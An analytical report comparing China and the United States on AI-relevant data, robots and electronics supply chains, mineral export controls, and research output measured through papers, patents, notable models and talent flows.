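Public text matters most for language models, and China has no advantage in it. Chinese pages make up only around 5 per cent of Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers start from, while English pages make up more than 40 per cent. This isn't much of a handicap, because Chinese laboratories can download the English pages too. But China's many internet users haven't produced a correspondingly large store of text for training. Much of what they write is inside apps that outside developers can't search.

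Behavioural data records what people watch, click on and buy. Companies use it to train recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show somebody. Lee's argument fits behavioural data best, since a company with more customers sees more choices and can predict the next one better. But this data doesn't teach a model to reason or write software, and it helps the company that collected it more than that company's home country. A large population isn't a decisive advantage even here, since Meta's apps have more than three billion daily users, over twice the population of China.

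Records of how people use AI models are more relevant to language models than camera and sensor data, because developers can use them to see which answers failed. China's supply of these records is growing fast. Its daily token use rose from just over 1 trillion at the start of 2025 to 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian Provincial Government. The records come from popular AI services, so having more cameras and sensors doesn't add to them.

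China's large manufacturing sector generates a great deal of industrial data, including machine settings, photographs of defects, maintenance logs and energy use. The official survey attributes about nine-tenths of the growth in data production in 2025 to companies, and manufacturing alone added 1.27 zettabytes. But a record from one production line may be useless on another with different machines or fault labels. The working group estimates that the data companies used for AI in 2024 equalled only about 7 per cent of the volume they held in storage.

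Robot data, the scarcest of these, consists of the movements, forces and camera images recorded while a machine performs a task. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, called the shortage a major bottleneck for humanoid robots, according to Xinhua's *China explores, develops better datasets for smarter digital future* (2026). According to the official survey, data production in embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical machine, grew by 477.78 per cent in 2025. The published accounts don't give the starting quantity, and because the field barely existed a few years ago, the total could still be small after growing almost sixfold.

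### What the government's data programme has achieved

Chinese officials seem to understand that volume isn't enough, because most of their data policy is meant to make existing data usable. In April 2020 the country's leadership named data a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. The National Data Administration has since tried to create a national market for data. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026) is the most detailed account of the results in English. The commission looks for risks from China, so its evidence of Chinese weakness deserves particular attention.

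The market's central institutions are data exchanges, government-run marketplaces where organisations list datasets for sale. The first opened in the southwestern city of Guiyang in 2015. The share of data transactions made on or registered with an official exchange rose from under 5 per cent in 2021 to around 20 per cent in 2024. Yet the largest exchanges each handle at most a few billion renminbi a year, in a national data market worth more than 200 billion (about $30 billion). As of 2023, most of the data sold in Guiyang came from government agencies and state-owned companies. These figures are uncertain because the exchanges don't publish detailed accounts and the Chinese sources sometimes contradict one another.

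The agency has also pushed ministries and companies to assemble "high-quality" datasets for AI. Liu Liehong announced that these totaled more than 500 petabytes as of September 2025. The total reached 1,565 petabytes by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Big data expo in China to showcase latest computing power, AI innovations* (2026), and 1,815 petabytes in more than 126,000 datasets by August, according to WAM's *China's data economy hits 6.78 trillion yuan amid AI boom* (2026). The total more than tripled within a year, so it probably includes a lot of existing material that was only recently registered.

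Even the latest total is only about 0.003 per cent of the 52 zettabytes China produced in 2025, which suggests how little of that data officials consider fit for AI. The total is still about 18,000 times the size of a language model's training text, so most of it must be images, video and measurements. The agency promotes an "AI-Ready" standard, under which a dataset should need little preparation and measurably improve a model's performance. That is the right test, but the published totals don't show how many datasets have passed it.

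The state's effort may matter most in labelling, because it takes a lot of human work. Seven pilot cities employ about 140,000 people to label data and have labelled more than 119 petabytes, according to Global Times' *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets*.

China also appears to lead in open government data, but the available counts aren't directly comparable. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai counted 478,205 open datasets on 257 local and provincial platforms in 2025, whereas data.gov, the US federal site, listed 363,521 in August 2026. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission puts these numbers side by side, although the Chinese count combines platforms from across the country and data.gov doesn't fully cover the data that many US states and cities publish on their own sites. A dataset can also be anything from one short table to decades of satellite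 images, and a city that publishes a separate file for each district will have a higher count than one that publishes a single file for all of them.

Quality is a bigger problem than quantity. As of 2023, 85 per cent of the data on China's open government platforms was incomplete. Datasets on the local exchanges are often duplicates or of poor quality. Some government platforms also require users to register a China-based account to download data.

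Companies hold much of the valuable data and mostly don't want to share it. The large technology firms consider their records a competitive advantage and have distrusted state-run schemes since the government's 2020 crackdown on the firms. Chinese law grants rights to hold data, process it and sell products made from it, but doesn't settle who owns it, so a firm that builds a business on a dataset can't be sure its position will last. In July 2026 the National Data Administration published trial rules for registering these rights, which may help. Demand is also limited. Only 11.65 per cent of the firms in the 2025 survey had bought any data, though the share was above 30 per cent in finance and software.

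The attempt to turn data into a financial asset has gone worst. Since January 2024, Chinese firms have been able to record data on their balance sheets at what it cost to produce. Some then borrowed against it or sold securities supposedly backed by it. By May 2026 they had issued 20 billion renminbi (about $3 billion) of these securities, but most relied on other income for repayment. The first to rely on data alone was issued that month, with a guarantee from a state-owned financial company. In June regulators stopped approving new ones. They objected to weak underwriting and to the many local government financing vehicles (companies that borrow for local governments) using them to get around debt limits. People in the industry said the data was unlikely to earn much money. An accountant can value a dataset at its cost even if no buyer wants it, so neither the balance sheets nor the securities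 are good evidence that China's data is useful.

It is too early to call the whole programme a failure. Under the official plan, translated by CSET as *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure Construction* (2025), pilots run from 2024 to 2026 and the main structure of a national system is due by 2029. If the system works, companies will be able to find data from other firms and public bodies in a common catalogue and obtain it under standard terms. Common formats would make industrial records easier to combine, but they wouldn't give companies a reason to share data that their competitors could use.

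### Whether scarce data matters more now

Like Luong, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that other data matters more now that leading developers have used most of the open web. The data that remains scarce is in companies' records, databases behind paywalls and machines that have never been online. China's programme targets these sources, and the United States has no comparable policy.

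The scaling formula lends this argument some support. The data term is largest when D is small. Developers of language models have already brought it close to zero, but robot developers still have little data. If a similar law holds for robots, a tenfold increase in data would cut the term by about half, as it does for text. Halving the term would improve language models only slightly and would require hundreds of trillions of tokens, but it could improve robots a lot, and one company might be able to collect the data. A few petabytes of the right recordings could then be more useful than all the zettabytes of surveillance video.

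As with Luong's physical loop, the benefit to China depends mainly on whether data from one firm improves models at others, and there is little evidence so far that it does. The National Data Administration has published 100 examples of data at work, and those the commission describes are ordinary improvements to public services and logistics. In Wuhan, for instance, a system that combines public traffic data helped to plan drug deliveries and manage warehouses, which is worthwhile but doesn't require any advance in AI. The official results mostly report how much data officials have counted, catalogued or sold. They don't compare a model trained on the pooled records of several manufacturers with models trained on each firm's records alone, which would be a more direct test.

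Pooling data is more likely to work in robotics than in ordinary manufacturing. Few companies have large private stores of robot data to protect. Most of the data still has to be created, and the state can pay for that without persuading anyone to give up an advantage. It has already funded centres where people teach robots by guiding them through tasks, including in Beijing, Tianjin, Shanghai and Hubei. The online retailer JD has opened an exchange for robot data, and Unitree has published a set of full-body movements that anyone can use. Foreign developers can also train on Unitree's data, so China keeps less of the advantage when its companies share more openly.

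## What China gains from its devices, robots and electronics factories

China has more internet users and more factory robots than any other country, mainly because it has more people and more factories. The United States has a larger share of its population online and more robots per worker. China's larger totals still help its companies, which can spread the cost of a new product over a huge home market. But China's refined minerals have so far given its government more bargaining power than its devices or robots have, because other countries can't quickly replace the minerals.

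### Internet users, phones and connected machines

At the end of 2025 China had 1.125 billion internet users, 80.1 per cent of its population, according to *China's internet users reach 1.125 billion, penetration rate tops 80%* (ECNS, 2026). The average for high-income countries is 93 per cent, according to the latest survey by the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, as reported in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026). At that rate, about 316 million of the roughly 340 million people in the United States would be online. This rate is probably close to the actual one, since the Pew Research Center found in 2023 that 95 per cent of American adults used the internet.

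China has about three and a half times as many internet users as the United States. Its population is about 4.1 times as large, and the share of its people who are online is about 0.86 times the American share. About 280 million people in the country are offline, nearly as many as the United States has online. Only 69.5 per cent of China's rural residents and 53.7 per cent of its people aged 60 and over use the internet.

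Smartphones follow the same pattern. Pew found that 90 per cent of American adults owned one. In China, 80 per cent of people are online, nearly all of them by phone, so ownership is probably close to 80 per cent, though that figure, unlike Pew's, includes children.

City News Service's *China 5G Adoption Crosses 70 Percent Milestone as Data Demand Surges* reports that China had a 5G "user base" of 1.32 billion at the end of September 2026, which must be a count of subscriptions rather than people. It is equivalent to 94 per cent of the population and exceeds the number of internet users by almost 200 million. Many people have more than one subscription. Xinhua's *China's 5G mobile subscriptions top 70 pct of total* (2026) puts mobile phone subscriptions at 1.85 billion at the end of July, or about 132 for every 100 people.

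China's 5G network covers every town and more than 95 per cent of administrative villages. In high-income countries, 5G reaches 86 per cent of people. China's three main operators also connect 2.99 billion machines to their mobile networks, about two for every person in the country. But many of these machines are meters, vehicle trackers and payment terminals, which send short readings of little use for training AI.

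The number of people using AI has grown faster than any of these. China had about 249 million users of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) at the end of 2024, 602 million a year later, and more than 700 million by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). That is twice the population of the United States. Most use it to get questions answered. But someone who asks one question a month counts the same in these totals as a programmer who works with a model all day.

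### Factory robots

China leads the United States by a wider margin in robot installations than in internet users. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, and the United States installed 34,200. In 2025 the figures rose to 354,000 and almost 38,500, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association and the usual source for these numbers. China's share of the world's new industrial robots rose from 54 to 59 per cent.

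| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 1,125 million | about 316 million |
| Share of people online | 80% | about 93% |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | about 2 million | 393,700 |
| Robots per 10,000 factory workers, 2025 | 193 | 323 |

The last row comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026), which ranks the United States eighth in the world for robot density and China nineteenth. China has five times as many robots as the United States but more than nine times as many factory workers (around 120 million against 13 million, on the federation's figures for 2024). Relative to those workforces, the two countries installed robots at almost the same rate in 2025, about 29 per 10,000 workers in China and 30 in the United States.

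However, China's robot density is rising faster than America's. It rose by 27 in a year while the American figure rose by 16, probably because fewer Chinese robots are old enough to need replacing. At these rates, China would catch up in about twelve years.

In 2024 the International Federation of Robotics ranked China third in the world, ahead of Germany and far ahead of the United States, with 470 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea leads world in industrial robot adoption* (2024). The federation later switched to updated Chinese labour statistics. Its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026) puts China at 166 for 2024, up 17 per cent on the year, which implies about 142 for 2023. The revision cut the 2023 density by more than two-thirds, mostly by counting more workers. On the revised figures, Chinese factories are less automated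 than American ones.

China is also the leading producer of other machines that sense their surroundings and move. It made more than 70 per cent of the world's electric cars in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. DJI, a company in Shenzhen, makes most of the world's civilian drones. Chinese firms shipped most of the humanoid robots sold in 2025, though worldwide sales were probably below 20,000.

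### How a working robot produces training data

Robot developers need records that link what a machine sensed to what it did next. They usually begin by having a person guide a robot through a task, by remote control or by moving its arms. Many times a second, a computer stores the camera images, the angle of each joint, the force on the gripper and the person's command. Someone marks which attempts succeeded. The developers then train a model, called a policy, to predict the person's command from the images and readings. When the policy controls the robot and gets stuck, a person takes over, and the computer saves the correction for the next round of training.

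Those corrections are more useful than one would expect from their number. A policy that imitates a person makes small mistakes, and each mistake leaves the robot in a position slightly unlike anything in its training data, where it is more likely to go wrong again. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated how these errors can accumulate. If a policy errs with probability e at each step in situations that the human demonstrator would have reached, the expected number of errors over T steps can be as high as eT², instead of eT. If e is 0.001 and T is 100, that means up to 10 errors instead of 0.1. Training on corrections can bring the number back towards eT, provided that the robot can recover quickly from a single mistake.

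Robots in a busy warehouse run into situations every day that confuse them and that researchers in a laboratory can't easily predict. This is the best reason to think that a country with many robots at work will end up with better robots.

Most of China's two million factory robots contribute little to this process. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes of movement. An arm that repeats one programmed weld qualifies without using any AI. Its ten-thousandth weld produces almost the same record as its first, so the data may help to predict when a part will wear out but won't teach a robot to handle an unfamiliar object. Robots that move among people and changing obstacles produce more useful data. Companies worldwide shipped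 almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics.

There is good evidence that robots can perform better when their training data comes from several kinds of robot, though this evidence doesn't come from China's factories. In 2023 Open X-Embodiment, an international project led by Google DeepMind, pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the method each laboratory had been using. Laboratories that already had a lot of data saw an improvement only from a much larger model.

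Sales are a rough test of whether data from Chinese factories is already giving Chinese manufacturers better robots. If it is, those manufacturers should be winning customers from foreign rivals. They passed half of the home market in 2024. But in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026), installations of Chinese robots grew by 15 per cent while installations of foreign ones grew by 27 per cent, and the domestic share fell from 57 to 55 per cent. This is weak evidence, because it covers one year and buyers of welding arms care more about price and precision than about a robot's ability to learn. It does suggest that any benefit from the data is still too small to show up in sales of ordinary industrial robots.

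The government wants to change this. Its plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy and aims to direct AI research towards physical uses, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). If the research succeeds, China will have unusually many factories in which to try the results.

### China's place in the electronics supply chain

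Making an electronic product starts with refining ore into pure metals and compounds. Component makers turn these into batteries, displays, circuit boards, motors and magnets. Chipmakers make the chips separately, using some of the most complicated machines in the world, and an assembler puts everything together.

China assembles more electronics than any other country, makes a large share of the components, and refines most of the world's supply of several important materials. It is weakest in advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the best ones, South Korean companies lead in the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

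The iPhone shows how China's role has grown. The economist Yuqing Xing calculated that Chinese workers and companies contributed $6.50 of the $179 it cost to make an iPhone 3G, or under 4 per cent, almost all of it for assembly. For the iPhone X, released in 2017, he put the Chinese contribution at $104 out of $409, about a quarter, because Chinese companies had begun to supply parts. The phone's main processor still came from Taiwan and its design from California.

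For robotics, components matter more than assembly. A humanoid robot needs dozens of motors, as well as batteries, cameras and gears, and Chinese phone, drone and car manufacturers already buy similar parts in huge quantities. A start-up in Shenzhen can therefore get new parts made quickly and cheaply. Its potential customers are also nearby, since Chinese electronics factories bought 96,400 robots in 2025, more than any other industry in the country. But it may still depend on an American company for the robot's computer, and several Chinese humanoids run on Nvidia hardware.

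### The mineral controls

China's control of refined materials lets its government restrict other countries' supplies, roughly as the United States restricts China's supply of chips. China accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of natural graphite and 36 per cent of mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 reported in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. It is also the largest producer of germanium metal. Gallium is used in power electronics and radio components, germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses, and antimony in flame retardants and some semiconductors. AI chips are made mainly of silicon, so a shortage of these materials does more direct damage to defence and communications firms than to AI laboratories.

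| From | Materials | Rule | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Gallium, germanium | Licence needed for export | In force |
| September 2024 | Antimony | Licence needed for export | In force |
| December 2024 | Gallium, germanium, antimony, superhard materials | Ban on sales to the United States, with stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Seven rare earths | Licence needed for export | In force |
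| October 2025 | More rare earths, some industrial diamonds, lithium battery technology | Wider licensing | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Under the licensing rules, an exporter applies to the Commerce Ministry and states who will use the material and for what. Officials can refuse the application or delay it. Delays can hurt a foreign industry without the government announcing any sanction, and Beijing can speed up or slow down approvals as relations change.

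China can sharply cut exports through licensing alone, as trade figures from 2024 show. It shipped no gallium or germanium metal to the United States in the first ten months of that year, according to customs data that Reuters reported in December 2024, although American companies had been among the largest buyers the year before. Direct trade had therefore ended before China banned it. China's total exports of antimony products fell by 97 per cent in October 2024, the month after it began requiring licences for them. The Rotterdam price of antimony trioxide, which is used in flame retardants, more than tripled during the year to $39,000 a tonne.

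China's April 2025 export controls on rare earths hurt more companies. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets in electric motors working at high temperatures. Carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks, and Ford shut a plant in Chicago for several days. Elon Musk said the magnet shortage was also affecting Tesla's humanoid robot. The controls therefore directly affect America's ability to build robots, though not its AI chips.

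### The truce and the extension of November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce in South Korea in late October 2025. The United States cut some tariffs and, for a year, suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended its October controls and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. The ban's suspension ran from 9 November 2025 to 27 November 2026, according to The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US*.

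Under the suspension, American companies could apply for licences again, but Chinese officials still decided who received them. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, makes the same point about the latest extension in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). She adds that a separate ban on sales to the American military, or for military purposes, has stayed in effect throughout.

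In November 2026, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to AI chips in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of export controls on dual-use items lapse, which required no new announcement. On 24 November it extended the suspension, but only from 28 November to 27 January, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). China had already extended its pause on the October 2025 controls by two months, to 10 January, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported. The wider truce also expires on 10 January.

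Analysts mostly agree that Beijing is waiting. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said China was being patient while the United States decided what to do, and that China still had "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the truce separate from the dispute over chips while retaining the ability to escalate. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis quoted by NDTV, thought Trump was more favourable to China than others in his administration, so Beijing wanted to protect its relationship with him. She expected reimposing the rare-earth controls to wreck the truce. Pressure on the truce was growing anyway, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 per cent rate for China.

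The evidence is mixed on whether the minerals give China real leverage. In 2025 its export controls helped push Washington into a truce, in which the United States gave ground on an export rule as well as tariffs. In 2026 the threat of the same controls didn't stop the United States from tightening its chip rules. The threat could still affect how strictly American officials enforce those rules, but that would be hard to see from outside.

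### Why the leverage may not last

The most immediate limit is that minerals are easy to reroute. In the five months after the December 2024 ban, the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined, according to trade data that Reuters analysed in 2025. Buyers paid more for it, and much of it probably came from China, since neither Thailand nor Mexico mines much antimony.

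The quantities are also small. The world produces less than a thousand tonnes of primary gallium a year, mostly as a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Other countries stopped recovering gallium because Chinese gallium was cheap, but they could add recovery to their alumina refineries. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on both gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or roughly 0.01 per cent of its output. Some companies, such as makers of missile sensors, could still be badly hurt, but the estimate suggests that cutting off these two metals alone couldn't force a major change in American policy. Cutting off rare earths is a stronger threat because many more factories need the magnets made from them.

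New supply takes time to develop. When China suspended the ban in November 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* predicted that none of the Western projects would reach a useful scale within twelve months and that meaningful output was probably years away. Investors also have to worry that China will cut its prices as soon as a competitor opens, so most projects need government money or a guaranteed buyer. Some manufacturers can replace gallium compounds with silicon, or use motors without rare-earth magnets, but switching is also slow because engineers have to redesign and test the products, which are often heavier or less efficient.

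Using its minerals this way also harms China. Its exporters lose sales, though the sums are small for a country of its size. More seriously, foreign buyers learn that they can't rely on Chinese supply, and their governments start funding alternatives they had ignored for decades. Nvidia argues against chip controls on the grounds that they push customers to become independent, and the same argument applies to gallium. It may apply more strongly, because refining gallium is much easier than making an advanced chip.

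China's leverage works faster than America's. A carmaker without magnets has to stop its production line within weeks, whereas a Chinese AI laboratory that can't buy new chips can keep using the ones it has. For a government that wants concessions before the next summit, threatening to cut off magnets is therefore more useful than threatening to cut off chips, even if the magnet threat won't work for as many years.

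## Does China's lead in papers and patents mean a lead in AI research?

China publishes more than twice as many AI papers as the United States and receives about six times as many AI patents. These counts are good evidence that China has a large and increasingly capable research community. They don't reliably show who leads at the frontier, because the companies that build the strongest models now publish little about how they do it.

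The table gives the main figures from Stanford HAI.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of citations to AI publications, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Among the 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Share of AI patent grants, 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Notable models, 2025 | 30 | 50 |

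### Papers and citations

Stanford HAI uses software to pick out the AI papers in OpenAlex, an open database of research. It found about 258,000 for 2024, two and a half times as many as for 2013. A paper counts once for every country where at least one of its authors works, so a paper by one researcher in Beijing and nine in Boston counts equally for China and the United States.

OpenAlex has no country for 39.3 per cent of the 2024 papers, a proportion that jumped that year, probably because record-keeping changed. Some accounts put China's share at 23.2 per cent, which is the previous edition's figure for 2023. China's share of all 2024 papers, including those with no country, is about a quarter lower, but Chinese output almost certainly didn't fall that much. Among papers with a known country, China's share for 2024 is 29 per cent and the American share is 12 per cent. The ratio of about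 2.4 to 1 is safer to use than either share, though it assumes that records are missing equally often for both countries.

The count covers only papers in English, so it understates China's output. CSET's rival count, which *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reproduces, includes papers in Chinese.

Incentives inflate China's paper count. For years many Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers in international journals, which rewarded researchers for splitting one result into several papers. In February 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop the bonuses. American academics also have career reasons to publish a lot, so it is hard to know how much of China's lead to discount.

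Citations are a partial check, since padded papers should attract few of them. The average American paper seems to receive about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one, based on each country's share of citations divided by its share of papers.

Even that may overstate China's position, because researchers tend to cite work from their own country. In 2024 the economists Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay compared citations in many fields with what each country's size would predict. They found that China had the strongest home bias of any major country. Once they corrected for it, China ranked fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. Their study covers science in general, and the bias could be smaller in AI, where Chinese and American researchers publish at the same conferences.

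China's position looks stronger among the most influential papers. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, American institutions contributed to 64 and Chinese institutions to 33. By 2024 the totals were 46 and 41. The American lead shrank each year, from 31 papers to 24, 16 and then 5, mainly because the American number fell. Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. Including those papers would give China between 41 and 56, depending on how many also had mainland authors, so China may already be ahead. The lists for recent years will also change as citations accumulate.

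### Patents

Press reports put China's share of AI patents at either 69.7 or 74.2 per cent. Both figures are shares of the AI patents granted worldwide in a single year. The first is for 2023, and Li and Yin take it from the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's survey. The second is for 2024 and comes from the 2026 edition. The newsletter CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* says China "holds" 74.2 per cent, but its share of all existing AI patents must be lower, because it received under 20 per cent of grants a decade ago.

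AI patents can be assigned to countries by where the applicant is based or by which office received the application. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) reports a different pattern when it sorts by applicant instead of by office. Stanford HAI seems to sort by office. It gives Switzerland only 0.21 AI patents per 100,000 people, although Switzerland has more AI researchers per person than any other country in its data, probably because Swiss companies file with the European Patent Office. If Stanford HAI does sort by office, it counts a patent that Samsung obtains from the US patent office as American, and the real American share is below 12 per cent.

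Analysts also disagree about which patents concern AI. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, report that only 40.5 per cent of the patents the US patent office's software labelled as AI were AI patents, and that the software missed 62.5 per cent of actual AI patents. They trained a language model to identify AI patents more accurately. On hand-labelled examples, 97 per cent of the patents it labelled as AI were correct, and it found 91 per cent of the AI patents, though it may do worse on borderline cases.

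Fang and colleagues' model identified 876,668 AI patents among American grants from 1976 to 2023, an average of about 18,000 a year. Stanford HAI counts only about 16,000 for 2024, after decades of rapid growth. Fang and colleagues must be using a much broader definition, and China's six-to-one lead may depend on a narrow definition. They agree that China has overtaken the United States in annual grants, but they find that AI makes up a broadly similar share of patents in both countries. Much of China's lead in AI patents therefore comes from its lead in patents overall.

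Subsidies helped to produce China's lead in patents. From about 2000, Chinese local governments reimbursed patent fees and often added a bonus, which made it worth patenting inventions that nobody would use. In 2021 the national patent office ordered them to stop subsidising applications by June and to end other patent subsidies by 2025, so they could still pay for some successful applications in 2024.

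American AI patents are cited more than Chinese ones partly because they are older, but the gap remains when patents of the same age are compared. Ten years after publication, about 19 per cent of American AI patents have never been cited, against 44 per cent of Chinese ones. Legal differences explain some of this gap. American applicants must disclose relevant earlier work they know about, so their filings tend to cite more patents, most of them American.

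The evidence conflicts on which country learns more from the other. Stanford HAI reports that American filings cite Chinese patents far more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on recent American work than American inventors do on recent Chinese work, and that Americans cite Chinese patents more intensively outside core AI. The two analyses use different databases and definitions. Stanford HAI's result is weaker evidence of influence, because long American reference lists could produce it even if American inventors had learned little from China.

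### Notable models and unpublished research

Epoch AI's list of notable models is the only one of these measures that counts working systems. Epoch selects models that advance the state of the art, matter historically or attract many citations. It credits a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works there.

The count depends heavily on how often companies release models. OpenAI accounts for 19 of the 50 American models in 2025 and Anthropic for 7, but that difference doesn't show whose models are better. Li and Yin's figure of 15 Chinese models for 2024 comes from the earlier edition, so it can't be used to show that China's output doubled in 2025.

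None of the measures captures what leading companies learn and keep to themselves. A researcher at OpenAI or Google who finds a cheaper way to train a model has good reason not to publish or patent it, because either would reveal the method to competitors. An unpublished discovery adds nothing to the counts of papers, citations or patents. It may help produce a better model, but that model is a single entry on Epoch's list, however many unpublished experiments went into it.

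Companies built about 92 per cent of the notable models in 2025. But the number of company papers among the 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, and developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code. This secrecy probably hides more American research than Chinese, because companies write about a quarter of American AI papers and 18 per cent of Chinese ones, and Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have been more willing to publish their methods.

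### Where AI researchers train and work

MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker is the best-known study of where leading AI researchers come from. It looks at people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. It counts them as coming from the country where they took their first degree. In the 2022 sample, 47 per cent came from China and 18 per cent from the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and only 28 per cent in China.

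China's position had improved quickly. In 2019, 29 per cent of the sample came from China and 11 per cent worked there, while 59 per cent worked in the United States. The American lead was larger among the researchers MacroPolo treats as the top 2 per cent, who wrote the most highly rated papers. More than half of them worked in the United States in 2022. The study covers only people who write conference papers, so it misses engineers at companies that have stopped publishing.

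Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States seem to have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed up 100 of the Chinese researchers from the 2019 sample who were then at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions. China's gains therefore probably come more from keeping its new graduates than from attracting emigrants home.

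DeepSeek shows that a Chinese laboratory can build a strong model mainly with people trained in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 researchers credited on the company's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. DeepSeek is unusually successful, however, so it can't represent the whole country.

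Researchers from elsewhere also seem less drawn to the United States. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* illustrates this claim with a chart of net flows, meaning arrivals minus departures. If the percentage refers to net flows, it could greatly exaggerate the fall in arrivals. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in a year and 900 leave. If arrivals then fall to 911 and departures stay the same, the net flow drops by 89 per cent, although arrivals fall by only 9 per cent.

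The numbers are also small relative to the 220,520 AI authors and inventors the same database lists in the United States. The American net gain averaged 26 people a month in 2025, or about 312 over the year, down from a peak of about 325 a month in 2022. Because the database leaves out China, it can't show whether fewer Chinese researchers are coming to America or more are going home.

### Papers on responsible AI

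Stanford HAI also counts papers on "responsible AI", its term for work on privacy, fairness, transparency and safety. It finds them by keyword search among papers accepted at six conferences. The United States led China by 788 papers to 322 in 2024, but China led by 812 to 394 in 2025.

Such a sudden reversal is hard to believe. The number of such papers from all countries rose by 243, or 19 per cent, while China's count rose by 490 and the American count fell by exactly half. Stanford HAI calls the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publications generally, but China had that lead in 2024 too. A change in how Stanford HAI matched papers to countries, or a simple error, is at least as likely as a sudden change in what researchers work on. The United States still has the larger total for 2019 to 2025. One year of data is not enough to support CIW's conclusion that China has made a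 "structural shift" in its research focus.

Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of whose AI is safer. Only 641 of the 1,521 papers deal with security and safety, and Stanford HAI doesn't break that group down by country. A paper on bias in loan decisions counts as much as one on keeping control of a highly capable system. Safety at the frontier also depends on what companies test before release and what they do about the results, and much of that work is never presented at a conference. Still, the count suggests that China has hundreds of researchers publishing on these subjects.

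### Is the volume noise, or a sign of things to come?

China contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, so Chinese research is not mostly padding. Fang and colleagues also offer some evidence on patents. They estimated the value of patents from how share prices moved when the patents became public, and found that AI patents were worth more than other patents in both countries.

That method works only for companies listed on a stock exchange, and universities and state-owned firms hold many of China's AI patents. Fang and colleagues assessed those patents by looking at who cites them. Private Chinese companies were more likely to cite patents from universities and state-owned firms than patents from other private companies. Patent examiners add some citations, so a citation doesn't prove that a company used the invention, but the pattern suggests that the state sector's patents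 aren't worthless.

The stronger claim, that volume predicts leadership, has partly come true, as China's growth in volume did come before its growth in influence. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, extrapolated past trends to forecast that China would overtake the United States in the most-cited 10 per cent of AI papers in 2020 and the most-cited 1 per cent by 2025. China has almost caught up even in Stanford HAI's top 100, a far smaller group that makes up about 0.04 per cent of a year's papers.

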